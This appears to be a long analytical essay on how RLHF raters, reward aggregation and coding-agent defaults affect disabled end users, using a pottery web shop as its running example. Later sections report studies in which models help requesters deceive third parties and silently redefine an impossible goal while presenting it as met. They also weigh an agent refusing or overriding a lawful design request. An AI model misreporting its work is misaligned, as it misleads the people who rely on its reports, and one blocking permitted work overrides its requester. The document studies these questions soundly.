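Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for raters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to judge itself. They can supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees. Each role implies a different way to treat disabled raters:

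| Role | Which disabled raters to recruit | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Those who judge as the developer would | Overrule or drop the dissenters |
| Evidence about facts | People who use many kinds of assistive technology | Find out who is right |
| Evidence about preferences | A share that matches the population | Keep the spread of answers |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

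Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Suppose a blind applicant rates pages A and B from the earlier example. Page A is polished but its "Buy" control has no name, and page B is plainer but works. She would nearly always choose B, while sighted researchers would mostly choose A, so her answers would count against her. If the researchers instead want pages that work for everyone, they should pick raters who can tell whether a page does.

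Whether a screen reader announces the "Buy" button is a fact, so the evidence role fits it well. Coyne argues that often only people in a given situation can foresee how a decision will harm them, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. For gathering this evidence, variety among participants matters more than matching the population. A screen-reader user, a screen-magnifier user and a voice-control user would together find more faults than three screen-reader users.

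Facts alone can't settle how much polish an online shop should give up to be easier to use, so it makes more sense here to speak of raters having authority. Coyne doubts that a single rater has this authority. A group can acquire it if it represents the population and the developer agrees to respect its decisions. But a random group of 50 people might not include any screen-reader users, and Coyne notes that small minorities may need more influence than their numbers would give them.

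Coyne recommends separate procedures for judging separate qualities. The developer could decide the tone of the shop's text, ask people who use assistive technology whether they can buy a mug, and let a representative panel decide how to weigh looks against ease of use. A single question such as "Which page is better?" mixes all of these. Averaging out the raters' differences would also defeat the purpose of recruiting them for their varied experience.

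### Can other people guess what an absent user wants?

Asking the existing raters to imagine being blind would be cheaper, but an experiment on welfare benefits gives some reason to doubt that this works. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims. The AI was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some gave their own view, while others answered as a member of the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

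| Sample | Claimants' own answers, compared with non-claimants' | Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | Claimants' guesses about non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 987 people, 20% claimants | 5.9 points lower | 6.4 points too high | 4.8 points too low |
| United Kingdom, 1,462 people, 48% claimants | 5.7 points lower | 4.2 points too high | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

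If the American non-claimants had assumed that claimants felt as they did, their guesses would have been 5.9 points too high. Trying to take the claimants' perspective therefore made their guesses no more accurate on average. The British non-claimants closed about a quarter of the gap, even though they were paid £0.03 for each guess within five points of the right answer. Having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference.

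An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), concluded that claimants understood non-claimants but non-claimants did not understand claimants. This is clearly true only of the British sample. The American claimants closed about a fifth of the gap, though only about 95 made guesses. In a third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Non-claimants overestimated how much both speed and accuracy mattered to claimants. Claimants made no significant error about speed but underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants.

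None of this concerned disability, and the errors were small on a 100-point scale. The experiment also measured opinions, while much of what a sighted rater misses on a web page is factual. A missing accessible name is harder for her to guess, because she has no feeling about it to start from, but she can check for one in the accessibility tree. The result is a reason not to rely on empathy, but it is weak evidence of how well a sighted rater would do with the right tools.

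### Recruiting disabled raters

Disabled raters would compare two pages as other raters do, but with their own equipment. At the pace and pay of the blind testers in Huq and colleagues' study, each comparison would take half an hour and cost $20. If disabled people made 16% of the 6,858 comparisons in *Arena Webdev Preferences*, their work would take about 550 hours and cost about $22,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

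The harder problem is that developers often treat disagreement between raters as error when they clean their data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of ratings of chatbot answers, in which raters clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of the comparisons. More than three quarters of the disagreements analysed involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, not just mistakes. A developer that drops raters who often disagree with the majority could easily drop blind raters.

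It would be fairer to check whether each rater answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings reflect no real preference, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could ask a blind rater to compare the same two pages twice, some weeks apart, and see whether she makes the same choice.

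Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that raters may understand a word like "helpful" differently. A sighted person asked which of two shop pages is better may judge the layout, while a blind person judges whether she could order anything. A concrete question, such as "Could you buy the blue mug?", would make their answers comparable. It would also show when both pages fail, which a comparison records as a tie.

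Even with good questions, blind raters cannot judge contrast, and one disabled group generally cannot represent another. A few raters would also have a lot of responsibility for representing everyone who uses the same tools.

### Letting disabled people write the criteria

Disabled people could instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading pages. For an online shop, one criterion might be "When I add something to the basket, my screen reader tells me." A script or LLM judge could then use the rubric to grade pages that none of the people who wrote it had opened.

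The rubrics for A11yn's 68 categories of practice request would take 204 sessions if three people each spent one paid 90-minute session on each category. At the same rate, those sessions would cost about $12,000. Having one person try every training page would cost more than sixty times as much. The developer would also have to pay for the judge.

The evidence for rubrics is indirect. In *WebDevJudge*, written checklists made experts agree more often. In *ScreenAudit* (2025), which used a language model to find accessibility errors in mobile apps, general accessibility guidance gave better results than the text of WCAG. This suggests that criteria based on experience could add something to WCAG, though the study did not test criteria written by disabled people.

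Coyne discusses a similar arrangement for chatbots, in which a group from outside the company chooses the principles and a model applies them. The model then extends that group's judgement instead of the developer's. But the model also interprets the group's wording, using what it learned from its training text. It could take "tells me" to mean a spoken message or a line of text that the screen reader never announces, and the people who wrote the criterion would not be there to object. They also can't list every problem in advance. A developer could let them try a sample of high-scoring pages from time to time and revise the rubric.

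### Hiring expert auditors

Auditors are most useful where a page either has a fault or doesn't. They know the standard and can describe a fault precisely enough for a developer to build a test for it. But their errors, which were common in the study of 22 experts described earlier, can enter the training data as facts.

Having a second reviewer check each case helps. For *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers, each with more than two years of experience in accessibility testing, check every case independently. They kept only the cases the reviewers came to agree on. Using two reviewers doubles the skilled work, and dropping the cases they disagree on may leave out the faults that are hardest to judge.

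An auditor who doesn't use assistive technology every day may also know the accessibility criteria better than the experience of using the technology, and so overlook the many problems that no criterion covers. Some auditors are disabled and can supply both kinds of knowledge, but one person's tools and habits don't represent every user's.

### Simulating users who operate the page

A model could also stand in for the missing user. The more promising version has the model operate the page with the tools that user relies on, such as a keyboard or a screen reader, and records where it gets stuck. *ScreenAudit*, for example, had a model analyse what a screen reader actually announced, so the model did not have to predict how an app would sound.

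Chen and colleagues tested how well browser agents, which operate web pages in a browser, find accessibility faults. They took 121 faults that human reviewers had confirmed on four realistic websites, including a shop and a forum. Each fault appeared in three tasks. In the easiest, the agent knew which control to examine and what to check. In the next it knew only the check, and in the hardest only a broad category, such as "Keyboard". The reviewers also repaired each fault, to see whether agents would report a problem that was no longer there. GPT-5.5 did as follows:

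| Category | Given the control and the check | Given only the check | Given only the category | Repaired control correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85% | 46% | 30% | 92% |
| Focus | 81% | 31% | 10% | 98% |
| Errors and status messages | 68% | 47% | 36% | 100% |
| Links | 65% | 56% | 35% | 89% |

The agent could usually confirm a keyboard fault that someone pointed out. But when it had to list every control that failed a given keyboard check, it found only 44% of them, and about two thirds of what it reported did not match the reviewers' list. A reward based on such reports would be noisy, though newer models may do better.

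The agent did better on keyboard and focus faults when a script first pressed Tab through the page and noted which controls the focus never reached. Neither giving it W3C's explanation of the relevant criterion nor letting it take more steps consistently helped. The script would probably help the pottery shop more than another page of guidance, and it costs almost nothing to run.

An agent that uses only the keyboard is an imperfect substitute for a blind person. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) recorded sighted, blind and low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. It also tested two models on the tasks under normal conditions, with only a keyboard, and with a magnified view, and found gaps in what the models perceived, how they reasoned and how they acted. If a model fails to buy a mug on a website, that is a useful warning. But a person might still give up on a purchase the model completes,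 because a model that reads the page's code instantly doesn't get tired of listening to a long menu.

### Playing a disabled persona

Telling a model "You are a blind customer" and asking for its opinion is easier still. In *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (2024), six designers talked to simulated people with complex needs and saw potential for greater empathy. But the study also concluded that designers need to know what data a persona is based on, and that personas should balance abilities with constraints.

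The best evidence for such simulations comes from other fields. *PersonaEval* (2026) cites replications in which language models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects in experiments on people, though they exaggerated the size of the effects and did worse on sensitive topics. A developer might therefore use personas to collect possible problems for real people to confirm. Researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates usability tests, treated its results as a supplement to studies with real participants. The paper raises the concern that others will skip those studies.

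*What Would GPT Click* (2026) is much more critical and calls synthetic participants "particularly untenable". Giving the models personas or making them reason first changed their behavior only superficially. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that models can misrepresent a group and make its members seem more alike than they are. That would be a serious fault in a model standing in for blind customers, because blind people often run into different problems on the same site.

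Disability researchers have made related objections to exercises that simulate disability for people, such as blindfolding a designer. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) summarises their concerns that designers may mistake a brief imitation for real experience and may come to think disabled people are less capable. One response is to involve disabled people in building the simulation. Seven people with vision impairments helped design *VIP-Sim* (2025), which shows designers how a screen looks with symptoms such as a partial loss of the visual field. Most of them felt it could reproduce their own symptoms, but they were unsure whether it represented other people's. *NeuroDivSim* instead shows designers its assumptions as rules they can edit, and its creators don't present the result as a neurodivergent person's testimony.

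In Coyne's terms, a simulated user may provide some evidence about facts, but it can't have authority, because no disabled person chose it or can correct how it represents them.

### Disabled people as requesters

A blind person who asks a coding agent for the software herself no longer needs a representative, because she can try the result with her own screen reader and tell the agent what to fix. *Band-aid accessibility*, a November 2026 post by the accessibility specialist Eggert, describes more and more disabled people building accessible features or whole apps this way. Eggert reviews dozens of projects a year and says their quality has rarely been as low as in 2026. He understands why people don't want to wait for mainstream developers, and although he is sceptical of language models, he refuses to blame anyone who uses them to remove a barrier.

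Eggert worries most about what happens later. A separate accessible version can fall behind the original, and rising prices for coding agents would make access an extra expense for disabled people. Companies may also do less about accessibility if they expect disabled people to repair their products. Eggert would rather companies fixed the products themselves and hired a blind interface specialist.

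This route could affect training too, because a requester's decision to accept or reject a page can become training data for the next model. If many requesters used screen readers, some of that data would reflect whether pages work with screen readers. Eggert doesn't make this argument, and his post gives no figure for how many such requesters there are. In the meantime, this route would not help the pottery's customer much. She could have an agent build her a better view of the catalogue, but she would still have to order through the potter's site.

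### Why adding raters may not be enough

Suppose the developer does recruit disabled raters, and 16% of its raters now depend on a screen reader. That share is invented and probably generous. The other 84% still value page A's polish at 0.5 more than page B. The affected raters value A at 4.5 less, because they cannot buy anything on it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 62% of votes from the first group and 1% from the second:

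```
A's share of votes = 0.84 × 62% + 0.16 × 1%      ≈ 52%
A's average lead   = 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × (−4.5)  = −0.30
```

Page A still wins the vote, although B is better by 0.30 on average. Making the barrier ten times worse for the affected raters would hardly change the result, because each of them has only one vote and already gives it to B. About 20% of raters would have to be affected for B to win the vote, but only 10% for B to win on average value.

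The new raters do shrink A's lead in the reward model from 0.5 to 0.1, but that may not help during training, because dividing by the standard deviation, as in the earlier example, discards the size of the gap. Combining raters' votes too early makes the problem slightly worse. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A's share rises from 52% to about 55%.

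Page C, which has A's looks and B's working button, tied with A before the new raters were added and wins 58% of the votes with them. Adding disabled raters can therefore teach a model to make repairs that take nothing away from other users, but it is much less reliable when the majority would have to give something up.

### What votes leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the pottery example, the hidden context is whether the rater uses a screen reader. The paper's own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so training removes information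 that a minority badly needs.

They prove that a reward model trained on votes with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats another option from the set. This ranking works well if hidden differences between raters affect every option in much the same way, because it then matches the ranking by average value. It can fail when only some of the options cause a serious harm and that harm falls on a few people, as with the nameless button.

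Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Page A would also get 52% if nobody used a screen reader and everyone preferred it by 0.1, but then A would have the higher average value, whereas here B does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The developer also needs other information, such as which raters used a screen reader or how badly a page failed them.

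A reward model can sometimes reveal that ratings depend on information missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 53% of the variation in value when the two kinds of rating were mixed, compared with 77% and 89% when they used only one kind. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced the share of manipulative prompts for which the model preferred a harmful answer from 32% to 13% in one version, and from 31% to 20% in another.

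For the shop, such a cautious score might put A below B, because raters disagree so strongly about A. People can also disagree strongly about a typeface, though, so a developer would still have to find out why they disagree.

### Other ways to combine the judgements

One alternative is to measure how well each page worked for each person and average the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such scores, instead of to choices, does recover average value. In this example, B would have the higher average. But the scores must share a common scale, and Freire's blind participants often gave the same problem different severity ratings. Raters can also exaggerate. If 1% of them claimed that a colour scheme made a page 100 points worse for them, they would outweigh everyone else's mild preference for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with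 the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Recording whether someone completed a purchase, and how long it took, leaves less room for exaggeration than asking how bad the page was.

Averaging also doesn't protect a group that is too small. If 5% of raters used a screen reader instead of 16%, A would win by 0.25.

A worst-group objective doesn't depend on a group's size. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a model to minimise the loss of whichever group it currently serves worst:

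```
minimise, over models:  the largest of (loss for group 1, loss for group 2, ...)

loss for a group = how badly the model predicts that group's choices
```

During training, the method gives more weight to groups with high losses. (It is abbreviated GRPO, as is the unrelated method used to train A11yn.) Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a small open model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model predicted the worst-served country's answers better than it did with ordinary training, and the gap between countries narrowed. They acknowledge that the method can lower average performance, and suggest a setting that balances average performance against performance for the worst-served group.

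The method tells the model which group it is answering, so the model can give Japan and Egypt different answers, but the potter has one public web page for everyone. If each page must have a single score, the worst-group loss for A and B is smallest when their scores are equal, because any preference for one page makes the predictions worse for one of the groups. The same is true of A and C, because sighted raters choose between those two at random and any preference for C makes predictions of their votes slightly worse. C therefore scores no higher for the repair, which ordinary voting had rewarded. Real training averages over many pairs of pages, which would weaken this effect, but the example shows that a method designed to predict a group's votes can fail to protect that group.

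The developer could apply the same idea to value. The affected raters lose 4.5 under A, and the others lose 0.5 under B, so B minimizes the largest loss to any group. Either version requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. A question about equipment, such as "Did you use a screen reader?", would be less intrusive than one about a diagnosis.

A minimum standard is simpler. The developer excludes any page on which a customer can't complete a purchase with a keyboard and a screen reader, then chooses among the rest by vote. This rules out A, and C beats B with about 60% of the votes. The standard needs no common scale and protects a group of any size, but only against failures that somebody thought to test. It also doesn't distinguish a page that barely passes from one that is pleasant to use.

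| Rule | Choice between A and B | If fewer raters are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A, with 52% | A wins by more |
| Average value | B, by 0.30 | A wins below 10% |
| Worst-group loss in predicting votes | Neither | No change |
| Smallest loss to any group | B | No change |
| Minimum standard, then votes | B | No change |

For software that many people use, combining a minimum standard with votes seems the best of these options. It can work even with few disabled raters, because they help write and check the standard and don't have to win each vote.

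### Who counts as a stakeholder?

Every rule in the table assumes that someone has already listed the groups. Choosing a rule and deciding who gets a say are problems in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI development. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which can include the general public. The pottery's customers are therefore stakeholders, even though they never use the coding agent.

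Bachmann and colleagues also argue that stakeholders could have a say in many decisions besides rating outputs, including whether to build a system at all, which data to collect and what the training should reward. Disabled people might have more influence over a coding agent by helping to decide that the reward includes a keyboard test than by rating thousands of pages under a reward without one.

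Since most affected people aren't experts in machine learning, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them. An organisation of blind people could negotiate with a developer in a way that a lone rater can't. But it may speak mainly for its own members, so the developer would need other groups to represent people with low vision, dyslexia or a tremor.

The groups may also deserve different weights at different stages. Blind people's views should probably count for more on what a screen reader announces than on the colour of a button. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a council that takes expert advice, to set these weights so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. They don't test one, and acknowledge that their mathematics can't identify marginalised groups or give them power.

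### Reporting results by user group

Evaluations can avoid some of these disputes by reporting each group's results separately. Suppose everyone who tries page A with a mouse buys a mug, and nobody who uses a screen reader does. If 16% of users rely on screen readers, the overall success rate is 84%, which suggests a decent page with minor problems. Separate rates of 100% and 0% show that the page fails every screen-reader user. An overall rate would likewise have hidden how badly blind people fared in the Disability Rights Commission's study.

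A benchmark for coding agents could report how many people completed each task with a mouse, with only a keyboard, with a screen reader, with magnification and by voice. Readers could then apply their own weights or minimum standard. Reporting the size of each group would also help, because results from small groups are uncertain. If 20 screen-reader users try an online shop built by an agent and about half of them succeed, the margin of error is around 22 percentage points. Twenty users are enough to detect a shop where nobody can buy anything, but too few to rank two agents whose shops work about equally well.

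## What should an agent do when requesters and end users want different things?

Suppose the potter sees separate results for each group and learns that nobody with a screen reader can buy a mug from her shop. She would probably ask the agent to fix the button at once. She had no objection to an accessible shop, but she neglected her blind customers by never thinking to ask for one.

At other times, requesters and end users share an interest. If the order form lets strangers read people's home addresses, the customers lose their privacy and the potter may lose her business. Their interests can also conflict. Suppose the pottery sells a mug-of-the-month membership, and the potter asks for a cancellation page with a hard-to-find cancel button, which would earn her money from members who give up trying to cancel.

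One way to tell these relations apart is to ask what the potter would say if the agent explained the problem:

| Relation | Problem | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | "Buy" has no accessible name | "I had no idea. Please fix it." |
| Shared interest | The order form exposes addresses | "Fix it before anyone finds out." |
| Conflict | Members can't find the cancel button | "I know." |

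Most accessibility problems come from neglect, since the potter gives up nothing by having an accessible name, and it doesn't change how her shop looks. But her wishes conflict with users' needs if her brand colour is too pale to read, or if testing would delay the opening. Even a requester who wants an accessible shop may decide to open tonight without testing it. Gorla (2026), in *Accessibility in the age of AI*, warns that teams who use AI to build faster tend to drop early research with users, and that their testers can't keep up with the amount of code.

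### Security holes that nobody wants

Research on security shows that requesters often don't get secure code from agents, even though they have every reason to want it. This casts doubt on the idea that agents write inaccessible pages because the people who request them aren't the ones harmed.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing a function, whole files or a large part of each project. Six coding agents had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked, then attacked the running program. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but no agent's code both worked and withstood the attacks in more than 25.1%.

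One task was to rebuild a feature that imports data archives. The agent, running the model Kimi K3, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that affected corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a tool that runs instructions hidden in them. Huq and colleagues' agents were similarly careful to make their code work, but never ran an accessibility check.

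Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to avoid, so the 25.1% is not a typical rate for everyday software. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of attempts on 48 other tasks. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed applications it examined, all of which agents had written from people's descriptions. Agents often recognised a security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

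Coding agents write insecure code partly because requests don't mention security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) leaves security out of its test requests because people who vibe code are typically unaware of the risks. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. Microsoft's one-sentence accessibility instruction had a similarly uneven effect.

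Agents did best at preventing memory errors, where the protection is a check next to the code they are writing. They almost never protected information that the program should have withheld, and the reminder hardly helped, because the description doesn't say who may see what. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without thinking through how people will use or attack it. Agents may similarly find some accessibility work easier than the rest. Using a native button is part of writing good HTML, but to put delivery charges where a blind customer will look for them, an agent has to think through how she will use the page.

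Some evidence from security also suggests that models repeat flaws in their training code. Experts who read 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. A new pottery shop's website has no original to copy, but a model can similarly reproduce a common habit, such as the clickable div.

Different models avoided different vulnerabilities. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, a far higher share than any single model achieved. A review by a second model might therefore help, and would be worth trying for accessibility too.

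The potter may eventually learn about a security hole, because a break-in can cost her money or bring complaints, but she may never hear from the customer who couldn't find the "Buy" button.

### Deceptive pages that nobody asked for

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, steer people into choices that benefit a company but go against their interests. A requester can get one without asking for it. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4) to build part of a fictitious web shop, then asked in neutral terms for changes that would serve a business goal, such as selling more. All 20 results contained deceptive designs, with an average of five each. The model gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern.

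Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, tested this with four models from 2025 and 15 parts of a shop, from search panels to cancellation pages. They generated 1,080 components, a third of them with each of these instructions:

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated priority | 52.5% |
| Business targets, such as maximising sales | 68.3% |
| Usability rules, such as giving clear feedback | 46.7% |

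Deceptive designs were much more common in some types of component than in others. They appeared in every special-offer banner and 82% of cancellation pages, but only 6% of search panels. Some cancellation pages played on members' fear of losing their benefits, and the most extreme offered a pause but no way to cancel.

The researchers defined deception broadly. About a fifth of the instances were colours chosen to encourage a click, and others were sign-up forms without a privacy notice, which a real shop might put elsewhere on the page. The standing instructions also told the models to imitate real shopping sites, many of which use such tricks. The 52.5% may therefore overstate how often customers would feel deceived. The increase under business targets is better evidence, because the researchers judged all three groups by the same definition.

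The rise under business targets was statistically significant, but the fall under usability rules was not. In a follow-up with two of the models, the rate fell from 54.2% to 38.9% under rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent, but the differences among the five instructions tested were not significant (p = 0.21). The whole decrease came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose count fell from 22 to 11 of 36 components, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17.

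These studies suggest that requesters and end users may not always want different things, even when a design harms the users. A potter who asks for "more sign-ups" has not decided to trap anyone, and she might object if she understood the page. The agent assumed a goal she didn't state, so her neglect may be what harms customers, even though the design looks deliberately manipulative.

It can be impossible to tell from outside whether a barrier is deliberate or careless. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found that at least half of 1,058 cookie notices broke British privacy rules. A third gave visitors no direct way to reject tracking, and another 17% made the reject option less prominent. The notices that broke the rules also tended to work worst with a screen reader. A site owner who profits from tracking has a motive to leave out "Reject", but an unlabelled button beside it may be the result of carelessness.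 A blind visitor has the same trouble either way, although a faint "Reject" button doesn't mislead her, because a screen reader reads it as clearly as a bright one.

### When the requester openly wants to mislead people

In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the user states the deceptive aim outright, for example by asking for a report that a failed software update succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the deception in none of its 120 responses, GPT-5.5 in 44% and Kimi K2.6 in 99%. The rates may differ for cancellation pages, but they show that a model's training can greatly affect people outside the conversation.

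Liu and colleagues counted a response as deceptive even if it came with a warning. This makes sense because the requester already knows what is in the warning, and the person she means to mislead never sees it. Warnings can help when a requester has neglected end users, but they do little when her aims conflict with theirs.

The benchmark also includes impossible requests, such as proof that a system has no defects after three days of testing. In only 2.5% of its responses, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. The rate rose to 55% when the request put pressure on the model, for example by mentioning the consequences of failure. In one response, it redefined a "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open blocking defects in the parts tested, without saying that it had changed the goal. A potter who demands a fully accessible shop by tonight could get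 a page that passes axe-core and an assurance that it is accessible.

### OpenAI's rules on third parties

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a "user" is someone who gives the model instructions, so the potter is the user and her customers are third parties. The model follows a chain of command that puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override.

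The customers have no authority in this chain, but their preferences can affect how the agent interprets an instruction. OpenAI wants its models to consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders", including third parties, when interpreting a request. This works well when the requester has merely neglected end users' needs. If the potter asks for a "Buy" button, she and her customers would all prefer one that works, so the agent should use the native button.

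Third parties get less help when the potter's clear wishes conflict with theirs. The model may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, but it should respect her final decision. It should not enforce laws or morality, and should refuse only when the chain of command requires it. In one example, the model helps with a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that its models should not autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity.

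The rules have limits that a requester can't override. In its overview, OpenAI commits to not letting people use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation. The passage seems to be about people who use AI to exclude others on purpose, which the potter doesn't do, though an accessibility advocate could argue that thousands of shops that blind people can't use amount to exclusion at scale. Her cancellation page fits "manipulation" better, but it is a much smaller abuse than the ones OpenAI lists nearby.

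OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document, so it is evidence of what the company intends but only a rough guide to what a coding agent will do.

### A request for pale grey captions

Suppose the potter writes, "Put the captions in our brand grey, #AAAAAA." On a white background, that grey has a contrast of 2.3, about half of the 4.5 that WCAG requires at level AA. The agent could respond in four ways:

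| Response | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The shop and the brand are hers | She may not know that some customers can't read the text |
| Comply and warn | She can make an informed choice | She may ignore the warning, and her customers bear the cost |
| Use a darker grey unless she insists | Customers are protected if she has no strong view | She named a colour and got a different one |
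| Refuse | Customers had no say in the choice | The agent blocks a lawful design decision, and she can use another tool |

The case for complying rests on the requester's autonomy. She knows her brand and her customers better than the agent does, and she has to live with the result. This argument is strong for the colour of her logo, which WCAG's contrast rule already exempts, but weaker for captions, which exist for other people to read.

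One objection to refusal is that nobody gave the agent the authority to settle a disagreement between the potter and her customers. Calling refusal paternalistic is a weaker objection, because paternalism means overriding a person for her own good, and here the agent would be protecting her customers. That objection fits better if the agent refuses because pale text might lose the potter sales.

Refusing to write text below the contrast limit also works badly, because the limit separates greys that hardly anyone can tell apart. Refusal would hinder people who need pale text for a good reason, such as a teacher preparing an example of bad design. The highest contrast is also not best for everyone, since some of Freire's dyslexic participants found black text on white painful.

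An agent that knows about an accessibility problem has little reason to comply silently. It can warn the requester in one sentence, such as "Some customers with low vision won't be able to read these captions, and #767676 would look similar." The warning works only if the requester reads it, though, and most participants in Mowar and colleagues' study stopped reading their reminders after the first few. OpenAI also worries that asking users to confirm trivial actions will train them to approve everything. The agent should therefore fix problems without asking when the requester loses nothing by it, as with missing names, and save its warnings for choices that only the requester can make.

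Whether the agent should default to a darker grey depends on how she phrased the request. If she asked for "soft, elegant captions", she didn't choose a colour, so the agent can pick a readable one without overruling her. If she typed #AAAAAA, silently substituting another colour would overstep OpenAI's rules and probably annoy her. A sensible policy is to choose accessible colours when the request allows them, and otherwise to comply and warn.

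The developer must also decide what kind of request can override such a default. If readable text were one of OpenAI's guidelines, asking for a "soft" look might be enough. If it were what OpenAI calls a user-level default, only an explicit instruction would override it. The stricter version seems better here, because someone who asks for a soft look has rarely thought about who can read the text.

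A company can also make a default stronger than it intended. Suppose the company behind the coding tool builds it on an OpenAI model and adds Microsoft's sentence, "All output MUST be accessible", to every session. The company's instructions take priority over the potter's, so the agent should reject #AAAAAA even if she insists. If the company wants her to make the final decision, it should add "unless the requester explicitly chooses otherwise".

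Sometimes the agent can give both sides most of what they want. This code uses the brand grey, but switches to a much darker one for visitors who have asked their device for more contrast:

```css
.caption { color: #AAAAAA; }

@media (prefers-contrast: more) {
  .caption { color: #595959; }
}
```

The darker grey has a contrast ratio of 7:1. Visitors who don't find the setting still get the pale text, so the setting only reduces the conflict.

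The agent should be firmer about the cancellation page. The potter wants the button to be hard to find because members will then pay for something they tried to cancel, and a warning can't change that. The agent should decline to hide the button and offer to build an ordinary cancellation page, which would cost her only the money she would have made by confusing people.

### Is there a neutral default?

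Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives some reason to think that an agent that simply obeys still takes a side. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the models ranked the stakeholders in a business decision, alignment changed the order of priority but did not make it neutral. A company that adopts a model therefore also adopts its developer's priorities, usually without seeing them.

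The aligned Llama model was also much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. Park uses a formula for how far a model's behaviour has to move before its usual choice stops being the more likely one:

```
minimum shift = 0.5 × ln(1 / (4 × p × (1 − p)))

p = how often the model makes its usual choice when nothing in the request favours either option
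```

If an agent chose readable captions 90% of the time, the minimum shift would be 0.51 nats of KL divergence, the measure used in A11yn's training. At 99%, it would be 1.61 nats, about three times as large. Better instructions may achieve a small shift, but the developer's training limits how large a shift they can achieve. Very firm accessibility training would protect customers from careless requests, but it might also prevent the potter from getting her brand grey when she has a good reason.

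Park studied management decisions and compared versions from before and after alignment for only one model, so the results may not carry over to coding agents. But the point about neutrality probably does, because an agent trained mainly on requesters' approval has already learned to put requesters first.

### Law as a way to represent absent users

Accessibility law gives absent users influence regardless of their number. A blind customer can complain about the pottery's shop without winning a vote or contributing to anyone's training data. In this respect, the law resembles the minimum standard from the comparison of voting rules.

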